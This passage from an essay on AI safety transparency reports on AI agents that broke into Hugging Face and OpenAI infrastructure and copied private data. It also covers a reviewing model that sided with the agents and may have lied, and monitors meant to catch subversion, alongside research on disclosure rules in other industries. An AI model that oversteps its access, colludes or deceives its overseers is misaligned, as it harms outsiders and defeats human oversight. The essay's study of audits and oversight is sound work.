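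The public can't tell whether OpenAI reported the break-in within the five days that the EU's Code of Practice allows, because officials keep such reports confidential. Some lawyers also argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. That argument is strongest for the model that drove most of the attack, an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. It is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release and whose agents copied private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

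## Who can check that a disclosure is true?

Most of what the public knows about events inside OpenAI before and during the Hugging Face break-in comes from documents that OpenAI wrote itself or had the right to redact. Those documents may be entirely accurate, but the public can't confirm that unless an outsider has enough access and time to check them and permission to publish the results.

Researchers were asking for such checks before ChatGPT existed. In 2020 Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and several dozen co-authors argued in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* that statements of principle were not enough and that developers should make claims outsiders could test against evidence. They proposed institutional tools, such as outside audits and rewards for people who find flaws, and technical ones, such as tamper-resistant logs and precise measurement of the computing power a project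 uses.

Brundage now leads AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes audits of frontier developers. In January 2026 it proposed four "AI Assurance Levels", which grade how much confidence an audit deserves. At level 1, auditors examine a system for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company provides. The better outside evaluations were already roughly at this level. At level 4, checking is continuous and should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors, so that governments could rely on it for a treaty. AVERI recommended level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Without a scale like this, a company can call almost any outside review of its work an independent assessment.

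### What each kind of check can establish

Larkfield, the invented developer with the half-strength monitor, disclosed that the monitor caught 312 of 400 planted cases. An outsider could repeat the test with 400 new cases of similar difficulty. A result from about 290 to 335 would fit the claim, since chance alone could easily produce that much variation. A result of 240 would suggest that Larkfield had miscounted or had planted cases that were too easy. The test would not show whether Larkfield kept the monitor running after the release.

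Outsiders can repeat a test only if the developer describes it properly. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers. It covers what a test measures, how the developer ran it and how the result affected the developer's decisions. Even a well-described test can mislead if the developer has tuned its model to the questions. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, therefore keeps some tasks to itself and checks whether a model scores much worse on them than on the rest, which would suggest that the model has learned the test.

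Competitors can test each other's models too. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. A rival has the expertise to find problems and little reason to overlook them, but these tests covered only models that were already public.

A compliance audit compares what a company did with what it promised. Larkfield promised to recheck a random 10% of sessions with the full monitor, and an auditor could confirm from the company's logs that it did. That wouldn't show that 10% was enough. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 are mainly compliance audits.

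Developers may eventually be able to offer something closer to proof for claims about computing power. During training, a developer can save the model's weights at regular intervals and give a verifier a cryptographic fingerprint of each saved version, which makes the versions hard to alter later. The verifier then picks some intervals at random, repeats the training for those and checks that the weights come out nearly the same. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 proposal for enforcing rules on large training runs is based on this idea. If a developer had falsified 50 of 1,000 intervals, a verifier who repeated 60 of them would catch at least one about 96% of the time. But repeating 60 intervals would take 6% of the original run's computing power, which is a lot for a frontier model.

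This method also can't rule out undeclared chips or show what the work was for. A verifier could have counted every hour of computing behind OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% and still have had to ask which projects counted as safety.

None of these checks would reveal that Larkfield could have waited four weeks, or that its head of safety objected to the early release. To find that out, someone has to read internal records or talk to the people who were there.

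### Six days inside OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the August report on the Hugging Face break-in, is the best-documented attempt to check a disclosure about an AI incident. Two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total.

They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did and why, whether they hid it and whether they worked together. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the nature of the test had contributed. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards had worked and how well OpenAI had investigated. It therefore did not cover choices between safety and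 speed, such as the early restart of the hacking tests.

The agreed period ended on July 13, before the agents broke into some of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, said in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that the break-in probably mattered more for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem. Redwood's chief scientist was on the investigating team, so his criticism didn't come from dislike of the investigators.

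Within those limits, OpenAI was fairly generous. It had planned for two days on site but invited METR's team back twice, and nine of its researchers answered questions in some depth. It first supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion, and on the last visit it supplied 1,196, selected by a simpler and broader search. METR then tested whether anything was missing by taking 100 random messages that the agents had sent and looking for the transcript in which each was written. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. This is a real check on completeness, although OpenAI supplied both sets of data and the investigators could not search its systems themselves.

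The team planned to stay two days but stayed six. Cotra told reporters that the team's view of the incident shifted "in big ways" over that time, and that it understood how the agents had organised themselves only on the last day. If the team had left after two days, it might have published a worse account, and readers would have had no way to tell.

The investigators were short of time because there was so much material. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and even if each had been only one million, a person reading eight hours a day would have needed more than 20 years to finish them. The investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model whose agents had taken part in the attack. METR found that it often accepted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and could not rule out that it had lied. The investigators couldn't run the main model involved, and OpenAI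 told them that its own researchers couldn't either. A month earlier, METR had called for investigators to be able to run the models and analyse training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. METR's private version had over 100 direct excerpts from the models' chains of thought, but OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. METR states on the first page that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions. A reader who relies on that statement is trusting METR instead of trusting OpenAI to limit its redactions.

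The report appeared ten days after the last visit, on the same day as OpenAI's own. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report, and their agreement did not include checking it. Their report therefore does not confirm OpenAI's explanation of how it missed the warning signs in May, which still rests mainly on the company's own word.

In a separate review of OpenAI's monitoring system, which overlapped with the investigation, METR and Redwood had much deeper access but less freedom to publish. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, two researchers could read internal code under escort. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted. The summary came out ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses they found in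 its working safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that outside assessors should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access". Reuters reported that, as of October 5, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports.

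*An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) describes Anthropic's eventual terms, and *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes OpenAI's. The table draws on Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and the long extracts that thezvi published.

| Arrangement | What the assessor examines | Access | Publication |
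|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Six people with company computers, office space and roughly the tools of Anthropic's own risk teams. No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic has no veto. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether it would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
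| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run so far | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI may redact confidential material |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with selected models, test results and safety-case documents | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
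| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Researchers work alongside OpenAI's, using Goodfire's own tools | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's staff, with some published |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. Reuters reports that METR had asked developers for timely publication and private interviews with staff.

Anthropic's terms are clearly better for METR on breadth and freedom to publish. But METR can't normally see the architecture of Anthropic's models, and the GPT-6 Astra dispute began over architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company fears leaks because assessors may also work for its competitors, though it says it will try to share such details after internal approval when the stakes justify it. If Anthropic adopted a design that hid more of a model's reasoning, METR might have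 to infer this from the model's behaviour or ask permission to see the architecture.

Some assessors at Anthropic have less freedom to publish than METR. The company sorts assessors into three tiers, and those in the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier. Anthropic may widen SecureBio's rights later.

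OpenAI's agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to add people to the list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

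For safety trade-offs, the narrow subjects of the four engagements matter more than the missing Slack account. thezvi observes that none of them checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour but got to examine only one training run, and a second assessment of OpenAI's monitoring is still to be agreed. Transluce may come closest to examining the decisions. OpenAI intends to let it study how test results affect releases, but only in a follow-up planned for early 2027.

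### Are companies' claims precise enough to verify?

Cotra thinks much of the talk about verification and auditing is premature. In her view, companies' public statements about the risk of losing control of AI are too general to confirm or refute, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control, and a good score may mean only that the model learned in training to do well on the test. She would rather outsiders formed their own hypotheses, looked for evidence in inventive ways and published as much of it as they could. Readers would still have to trust these investigators not to lie, but could judge the difficult scientific questions for themselves.

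Apollo's assignment at OpenAI is mostly research, though companies might call it an audit. Apollo will assess the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. No search could confirm this, because a subtle attempt may look like ordinary work, though a single clear case would refute it. Apollo will also assess whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind subversion, which requires devising attempts and seeing which ones the monitors miss.

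METR's record suggests that checking a company's claims can still be worthwhile. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. For a later review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had access to five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. A reviewer with that material can tell readers whether the company's argument is coherent and whether the redactions hide a weakness in it, though it can't prove that a model is safe.

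Many statements about a company's own conduct are also precise enough to check now, before the science of misalignment matures. For example, an auditor could review every serious alarm from the last quarter and count how often OpenAI's staff met their 30-minute deadline for clearing the alarm or pausing the activity.

Cotra's argument therefore applies to some parts of a safety trade-off more than others. Larkfield's forecast that its monitor would miss about 11 serious actions depends on how a new model behaves, and an assessor might have to run experiments to assess it. But which monitor Larkfield ran, what it turned down, when, and who objected are facts about a company, and ordinary audit methods can establish most of them. If audits had to wait for better science, developers could keep breaking plain promises in the meantime. Cotra regards audits as valuable and doesn't ask for them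 to wait, but a company might use her order of priorities as a reason to delay them.

Audits could also make claims more precise if auditors were willing to report that a phrase such as "appropriate monitoring" is too vague to test. To do so, they would need to be independent enough to risk annoying the company.

### Invited guests, and few of them

At present, assessors get access because companies invite them. METR took no fee for the Hugging Face investigation, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000, and the access itself was worth more. METR admits in a footnote that its team knew the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but a less scrupulous assessor would feel the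 same pressure and not disclose it.

Anthropic requires its assessors to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially. That removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but Anthropic and OpenAI still choose who examines them. Goodfire's relationship with OpenAI looks more awkward. thezvi describes its role as closer to contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned OpenAI down, which suggests some independence, but few auditors have to consider a purchase offer from the company they are assessing.

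Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that outside evaluators often get limited access to models, little information and little time. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means, so a company can decide for itself that it has provided enough.

Having too few reviewers is a problem even where access is good. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects a team that size to spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents. Six people can still investigate a few questions well, but their silence on everything else doesn't mean they approve of it.

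Outside checks also keep relying on the same few people. METR works inside Anthropic and OpenAI, helped to investigate Hugging Face, and earlier in the year assessed agents at four companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). If one company fell out with METR, the public would lose much of the existing outside scrutiny. Measures against leaks make the shortage of assessors worse. METR's team at Anthropic can't share what it learns even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects, and the companies have discussed barring assessors from working at two developers at once. Such rules protect trade secrets, but they also stop the people best placed to compare two companies' safeguards from doing so.

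### What employees know

An assessor sees what a company recorded and whatever else the assessor thinks to ask for. An employee may remember that the team had a better monitor ready and dropped it because of the launch date, even if nobody wrote down the reason. For example, two OpenAI employees warned about poor monitoring before the escape, but their warnings were outside the scope of METR's investigation.

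Employees are not a complete check either. They may know only their own team's side of an argument, or hold a grudge, and they can rarely publish the documents that would prove them right. An assessor who hears an employee's account can look for those documents. Because employees and assessors are more useful together, the terms on which they may talk to each other are important.

A dispute at OpenAI has made such conversations riskier. Around the start of October the company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR's investigation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, without giving details, that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni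 wrote that the company had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and denied sharing its intellectual property.

OpenAI says the three researchers it fired broke clear rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group. OpenAI has not published details, so outsiders can't tell who is right. The three warned in a letter, described in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Employees could be afraid even if OpenAI had good grounds for the firings, because they don't know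 exactly what the three did wrong and can't be sure how to avoid it.

California law may not protect an employee who confides in an embedded assessor, because the assessor is not clearly among the people to whom covered employees can report. Anthropic at least allows its staff to share most information with METR's team as they would with a colleague.

OpenAI's agreement with Apollo contains a more cautious rule. Suppose an employee tells Apollo that executives turned down a stronger monitor to save a month. Apollo can publish this only if it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions, but it can't repeat what the employee said.

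## What has mandatory disclosure achieved in other industries?

Even a true disclosure that an outside assessor has confirmed may not change what a company does. Over the decades, governments have required factories to publish their pollution, restaurants their hygiene grades, hospitals their death rates and drug companies the results of their trials. Researchers have studied some of these rules closely enough to suggest when publication changes behavior.

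### From publication to changed conduct

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) compares eighteen disclosure rules, fifteen of them American, and describes how such rules work as an "action cycle". In this cycle, a company publishes information, and users such as customers, investors or neighbours see it, understand it and change a decision because of it. The company notices, works out why, and improves its product or practices.

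Users rarely look for information, but they act on it when it matters to them, reaches them where they make the decision, and is easy to understand. A hygiene grade in a restaurant window meets all three conditions, unlike the data sheets that American employers must post about hazardous chemicals. In one study that Fung and colleagues cite, workers understood only about 60% of what the sheets contained. Even a worker who understood everything might have had no other job to go to.

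The cycle can also fail on the company's side. American employers must give 60 days' notice before they close a plant. The notice is easy to understand, but it comes after the company has decided. Of the eight rules that Fung and colleagues examined most closely, only corporate financial reporting and restaurant grades had become a regular part of how companies made decisions.

A disclosure rule fails if any one step between the notice and the developer's response fails. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, tells its 1,000 business customers that its monitor will run at half strength for four weeks. 400 customers read the notice, 200 of them understand what it means for their data, and 20 of those move to a competitor. Larkfield has lost 2% of its customers and may decide differently next time, unless it blames the loss on its prices. But if every customer has signed a contract for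 the year, Larkfield loses nobody, however clear the notice is.

Managers sometimes act before users of the disclosed information do, because they expect a bad reaction. Weil, Graham and Fung (2013), in *Targeting Transparency*, cite chemical companies that cut their pollution before the public and press had responded to the disclosed figures. But managers have to believe the reaction could hurt the company, so they have little reason to act if they know their customers can't leave.

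### Toxic pollution: how much of the fall was real?

Since 1987 American factories have had to report their releases of listed chemicals to a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory. Reported releases fell by 37% between 1988 and 1993, and by another 10% between 1993 and 1998. Many people credit the inventory with this decline, but it is unclear how much releases actually fell and how much of that fall was due to publication.

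Factories report their own figures, most of which come from engineering calculations instead of measurements. Surveys in the early years found that many reported reductions came partly from changes in accounting, such as a new method of estimating. The reporting thresholds also distort the figures. *What do we really know?* (Bennear, 2008) studied this effect with data from Massachusetts. A plant generally had to report a chemical only if it made or processed more than 25,000 pounds of it a year. If the plant cut that amount from 26,000 pounds to 24,000, it could stop reporting, and its releases would vanish from the database even though most of them continued.

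Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared factories' pollution reports with readings from government monitors. When factories reported large drops, the monitors did not always show matching reductions. The researchers also checked the reported numbers against Benford's law, a pattern found in many sets of real measurements, in which about 30% of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. The reports for lead and nitric acid did not fit this pattern, which suggests that plants were not estimating these two heavily regulated chemicals accurately.

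Bad data can also make pollution look worse than it is. ProPublica assigned a reporter to investigate apparently dangerous emissions in Portland, and the alarm turned out to be false.

Even the real reductions may have had other causes. In the same years, the Environmental Protection Agency ran a voluntary programme to halve releases of 17 chemicals, and several states had their own rules. Bui's study of oil refineries, *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, found that their reductions in toxic releases were closely related to ordinary regulation of other pollutants. James Hamilton concluded in his 2005 book on the inventory that nobody can say what fraction of the reported fall came from publication.

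The public took some notice. Moulton, Sanders and Wentland (2018) found that when power plants and other industries joined the inventory in March 2000, home prices near the newly listed plants fell immediately. But homeowners bore that loss, and as Fung and colleagues point out, a polluter has little reason to respond when its neighbours move away. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, a review of case studies, found that environmental disclosure rules often fail to change behaviour, and that those that work through the law show the most promise.

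A frontier developer that counts its own security incidents has much the same freedom as these factories. It can report fewer incidents next year by preventing them, defining them more narrowly or looking for them less carefully.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. A month later, the county voted to turn its existing hygiene inspections into letter grades for restaurants to display in their windows. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) studied the effects of this change by matching inspection scores from 1996 to 1998 with tax records for 13,544 restaurants, and by using differences in when cities within the county made display compulsory.

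Restaurant hygiene grades raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the grades were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its hygiene. Afterwards, where restaurants had to display their grades, an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B. Customers used the grades, which gave restaurants a financial reason to care about hygiene.

Some of the improvement probably came from lenient grading. After grading began, a suspicious number of restaurants scored exactly 90, the lowest score that earned an A. The Transparency Policy Project reports that Daniel Ho of Stanford later found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent inspectors in New York.

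Jin and Leslie used hospital records to test whether kitchens had really become cleaner, and estimated that mandatory grades had reduced admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. The result became one of the best known in disclosure research. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grades, and *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that people cited the result in 61% of the local debates it examined.

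Ho and his co-authors had accepted the result until they tried to design a trial of restaurant grades in Seattle. They then extended the hospital data from 5 years to 26 and found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades began. Admissions in Los Angeles had peaked around 1994 and were already falling. The outbreak was milder in the rest of the state, so its end in Los Angeles could look like an effect of the grades.

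Ho and colleagues ran the original analysis on other Southern California counties, where grading hadn't changed, and found almost the same "effect". They also found that the statistical model wrongly assumed that, outside Los Angeles, admissions for foodborne illness followed the same trend as admissions for other digestive disorders. The two actually moved in opposite directions. Removing this assumption made the estimated effect smaller, but some of it remained when Los Angeles was compared with the rest of California, as in the original study. The effect disappeared when the researchers also limited the comparison to the rest of Southern California, or when they kept the original comparison but included illnesses from campylobacter, another common cause of food poisoning.

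In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion but narrowed it. The fall in Los Angeles is pronounced compared with central and northern California but statistically insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggest that the grades may have improved restaurants in neighbouring counties too. This may be so, but it can't explain the part of the fall that came before the grades, so the outbreak is the better explanation.

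Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. The Los Angeles grades therefore remain good evidence that a simple disclosure can change what customers and businesses do, but weak evidence that it made anyone healthier. This also matters for the theory, because Fung and colleagues treated the grades as a model for other disclosure rules.

Later evidence from San Francisco supports their point about where information appears. According to *Digitizing Disclosure*, showing hygiene scores on the review site Yelp cut purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to others. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants cut intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received one warning were less likely to receive a second.

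### Heart surgery report cards

New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery in December 1990, and each surgeon's in 1992. Pennsylvania published both in November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon examining a patient knows more than a database records. Surgeons could therefore improve their figures by declining patients who were sicker than they looked on paper. In one survey, 63% of heart surgeons admitted they had begun to accept only healthier patients.

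Earlier studies had found that fewer bypass patients died after the report cards appeared. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) pointed out in *Is More Information Better?* that these studies left out people whom surgeons had turned away. Their own study followed almost 1.8 million elderly Americans who went to hospital with a heart attack between 1987 and 1994, whether or not they had surgery. Hospitals have little control over who has a heart attack, so they could not easily choose which patients were in this group. The researchers compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states.

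The share of heart attack patients who had a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of about 13%. All of the increase was among healthier patients, who gained little from it. Among sicker patients (those who had been in hospital the year before), readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points from a base of 9.4%, and second heart attacks rose by about half a point from 5.5%. One version of the analysis found that deaths among these sicker patients rose by 0.8 points, while the other found no clear change.

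When Dranove and colleagues looked only at people who had received a bypass, as the earlier studies had, they too found that deaths fell by about one percentage point. So the published measure improved even though the sickest patients did worse.

The report cards also had a benefit, because more of the severely ill patients went to teaching hospitals. But Dranove and colleagues concluded that the cards did more harm than good in the short run. Their data end in 1994, so they don't show whether hospitals improved their surgery later.

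AI developers could select their cases in a similar way. If a regulator ranked them by serious incidents per million sessions, Larkfield could improve its rank by steering customers towards simple tasks. It could also keep its riskiest work on internal models that the ranking didn't cover.

### When a warning makes advice worse

A company that admits a weakness may expect readers to take it into account. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested a similar expectation in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). In their experiment, some students guessed how much money was in jars of coins that they saw briefly from a distance, with advice from other students who could examine the jars closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high. Some guessers learned that their adviser gained from high guesses, while others with such an adviser did not.

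| What the adviser gained from | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | About $16 | About $14 |
| A high guess, not disclosed | About $20 | About $17 |
| A high guess, disclosed | About $24 | About $18 |

Guessers who knew about the conflict of interest discounted the advice by about $6 instead of $3. But the advisers had raised their figures by $4, so the warning left the guessers worse off. Advisers may have exaggerated to make up for the expected discount, or felt free to exaggerate because the guessers had been warned.

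The experiment involved small sums and advisers with no reputation to protect, so companies may not behave the same way. But it shows a problem with vague admissions. The guessers knew the direction of the bias but not its size. Readers of a system card that says a test "may underestimate" a risk are in the same position, and the people who wrote it may feel that they have done their duty. Larkfield's specimen disclosure partly avoids this by giving a range for the number of missed actions.

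### Clinical trials and unused penalties

Drug companies and universities could once leave disappointing trials unpublished, so doctors could think a treatment was better than it was. US law now requires the sponsors of many trials to post their results on a government website, normally within a year of finishing the main measurements. Anyone can look up whether a trial's results are missing.

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials that were due to report. Sponsors had posted results for 64% of them, but only 41% on time. Companies complied more often than universities and other non-industry sponsors, and compliance had not improved since mid-2018.

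The Food and Drug Administration can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 for each day its results are late, or over $3.6 million for a year, but it had never done so at the time of the study. In April 2021 it sent its first formal notice of noncompliance, to the company Acceleron, which then submitted its results. One case is weak evidence, but it suggests that some sponsors can comply quickly when asked.

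A 2022 audit by the US health department's inspector general examined 72 clinical trials funded by the National Institutes of Health whose results were due in 2019 and 2020. Only about half had met the reporting requirements. The institutes had continued to fund researchers who broke them.

Outsiders have even less chance of noticing a breach of California's AI law. Anyone can see that a trial result is missing, but developers send their summaries on internal models to a state office in confidence, so only that office can tell whether one is late.

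### Is mandated disclosure a failure in general?

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think such disappointments are normal. They called mandated disclosure a "spectacular failure" in a 2011 article and extended the argument in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014). They argue that for a disclosure rule to work, lawmakers must choose the right information, companies must present it well, and ordinary people must read it, understand it and use it. Each step often fails, so they rarely all succeed.

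Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt that better drafting can solve this. Simple labels leave out much of what matters in a complicated choice, and full explanations are too long to read. Each new notice also competes for attention with the many that people already ignore. Lawmakers keep passing disclosure rules anyway, because the rules cost the government little and offend few people. A legislature may then believe it has dealt with a problem that needed a stricter law.

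California's record on AI fits this last point fairly well, since the state adopted SB 53 only after the governor vetoed the stricter SB 1047.

The legal scholar Richard Craswell gives the best reply in *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*. He argues that whether a disclosure rule succeeds depends on its aim. If the aim is static, meaning to help people choose better among existing products, the rule fails when they don't read the label. A rule with a dynamic aim is meant to push companies to improve their products, and it can succeed even if most people ignore the label, as long as a few attentive customers or a manager's fear of embarrassment creates enough pressure. In Los Angeles, for example, diners who never look at the restaurant grades may still eat food from cleaner kitchens because of them.

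Disclosure can also work when few ordinary people read it. American banks must publish data on their mortgage lending, which few borrowers consult. Fung and colleagues describe how community groups and regulators use the data when a bank wants to merge with another and most needs their approval. System cards work in a similar way. A typical ChatGPT user won't read hundreds of pages about monitorability, but journalists, rival researchers and METR's staff will.

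Ben-Shahar and Schneider are therefore persuasive about documents written for consumers, but less so about documents that specialists can use. Even specialists can do little, though, if the company has nothing to fear from them. Weil and colleagues, who are much more favorable to disclosure, advise governments to use other tools when there is no agreement on how to measure a risk, when the risk is hard to explain, or when the responsible agency is too weak to supervise the rule.

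### Which conditions hold for AI developers?

Disclosure has worked best where users could compare companies on the same measure. In Los Angeles, for example, the same county inspectors graded all competing restaurants. Frontier developers, by contrast, mostly run their own tests and define their own incidents. The Foundation Model Transparency Index compares how much they publish, not how safe they are. Some common measures are feasible. For example, an outside body could plant the same dangerous actions in each developer's systems and publish how many the monitors caught. It would have to change the cases often and keep them secret, or developers would tune their monitors to the test.

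Users also need a real choice. Many of an AI developer's customers have one, since several companies sell capable models, and large businesses and governments can put safety terms in their contracts. People who never bought the product have no such choice. Hugging Face could not have protected itself by choosing a different supplier, because someone else was running the agents that attacked it. Like the neighbours of a chemical plant, such outsiders need a regulator, a court or a worried customer to act for them. Economists' argument that safe companies will disclose voluntarily also fails when strangers bear most of the harm, because those strangers aren't the ones choosing what to buy.

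Outcomes must be frequent enough to show whether a company's claims are true. Restaurants in Los Angeles had about two inspections a year, and deaths after bypass surgery are frequent enough to compare hospitals, though not always individual surgeons. AI developers have plenty of small failures to count, such as blocked attempts to leave a sandbox or alarms that staff cleared too late. But the public could learn very little from a decade without a catastrophe about which developer was safer. If one developer runs a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another a 0.1% chance, the riskier developer still has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one, against 99% for the safer developer. Counts of small failures help only if they predict large ones, and nobody has established that they do.

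The last condition, that someone applies the penalties, is not yet met. California and the European Commission can seek or impose fines, but neither is publicly known to have fined a frontier developer under its AI law. The laws are new, so the lack of fines is weaker evidence of neglect than it was for missing trial results, where regulators had been able to impose fines for years. Regulators could start with breaches that an ordinary audit can establish, such as a missed deadline or a failure to follow a written policy.

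## If everything were disclosed, would trust still be needed?

Larkfield, the invented developer, halved its monitor's budget for four weeks to release its new agent, L-4, early. Suppose it now publishes the whole file on that decision, including the parts it had kept for the regulator and the assessor, and the assessor has checked every figure and found no mistakes. A business customer that reads the file must still decide whether to give L-4 access to its data. It still relies on Larkfield to be honest about facts, to be competent, to judge well where the facts don't settle a question, and to keep its promises.

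### Four kinds of reliance

Disclosure replaces trust in a developer's honesty more than it replaces other kinds of trust. Once an assessor has repeated the test with planted cases, the customer no longer has to take Larkfield's word for how many of them the weaker monitor catches. But a reader can't tell whether a file is complete, however large it is. If Larkfield ran the test three times and published only the best result, every number in the file could still be true. An assessor can search for the other two runs, but if it finds none, it can report only that it found none.

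A company can also publish accurate figures from a bad test, which is a matter of competence. If Larkfield publishes the planted cases, specialists can judge whether they resemble real misbehaviour, and a customer without their training can rely on them instead of the company. A record of past forecasts helps even a customer who understands none of the technical detail. Suppose Larkfield had made ten forecasts, each with a range it thought 80% likely to contain the true number, and only four did. A forecaster with accurate 80% ranges would do that badly less than 1% of the time. A good record would be reassuring, but it would cover only earlier models, all less capable than L-4.

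Judgement under uncertainty is harder to replace. Larkfield expected the early release to bring in about $40 million more than waiting would have, and to let through 8 more serious unauthorised actions. Suppose everyone accepts both numbers. Nearly all such actions do little harm, but a few cause $1 billion of damage each, mostly to strangers, and nobody knows what share do. If the share is one in 1,000, the expected damage is $8 million, well below the extra revenue. At one in 100, it is $80 million, twice the revenue. The expected damage equals the revenue at one in 200.

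Larkfield would have to see about 600 missed actions pass without a disaster to be fairly sure that fewer than one in 200 leads to one. It expects 11 missed actions every four weeks, so this would take more than four years, and it has to decide by March 2. Readers would learn from full disclosure who made the decision and that they assumed a rate of one in 1,000. They could object if they found that rate too optimistic, but the disclosure could not show that the decision was right.

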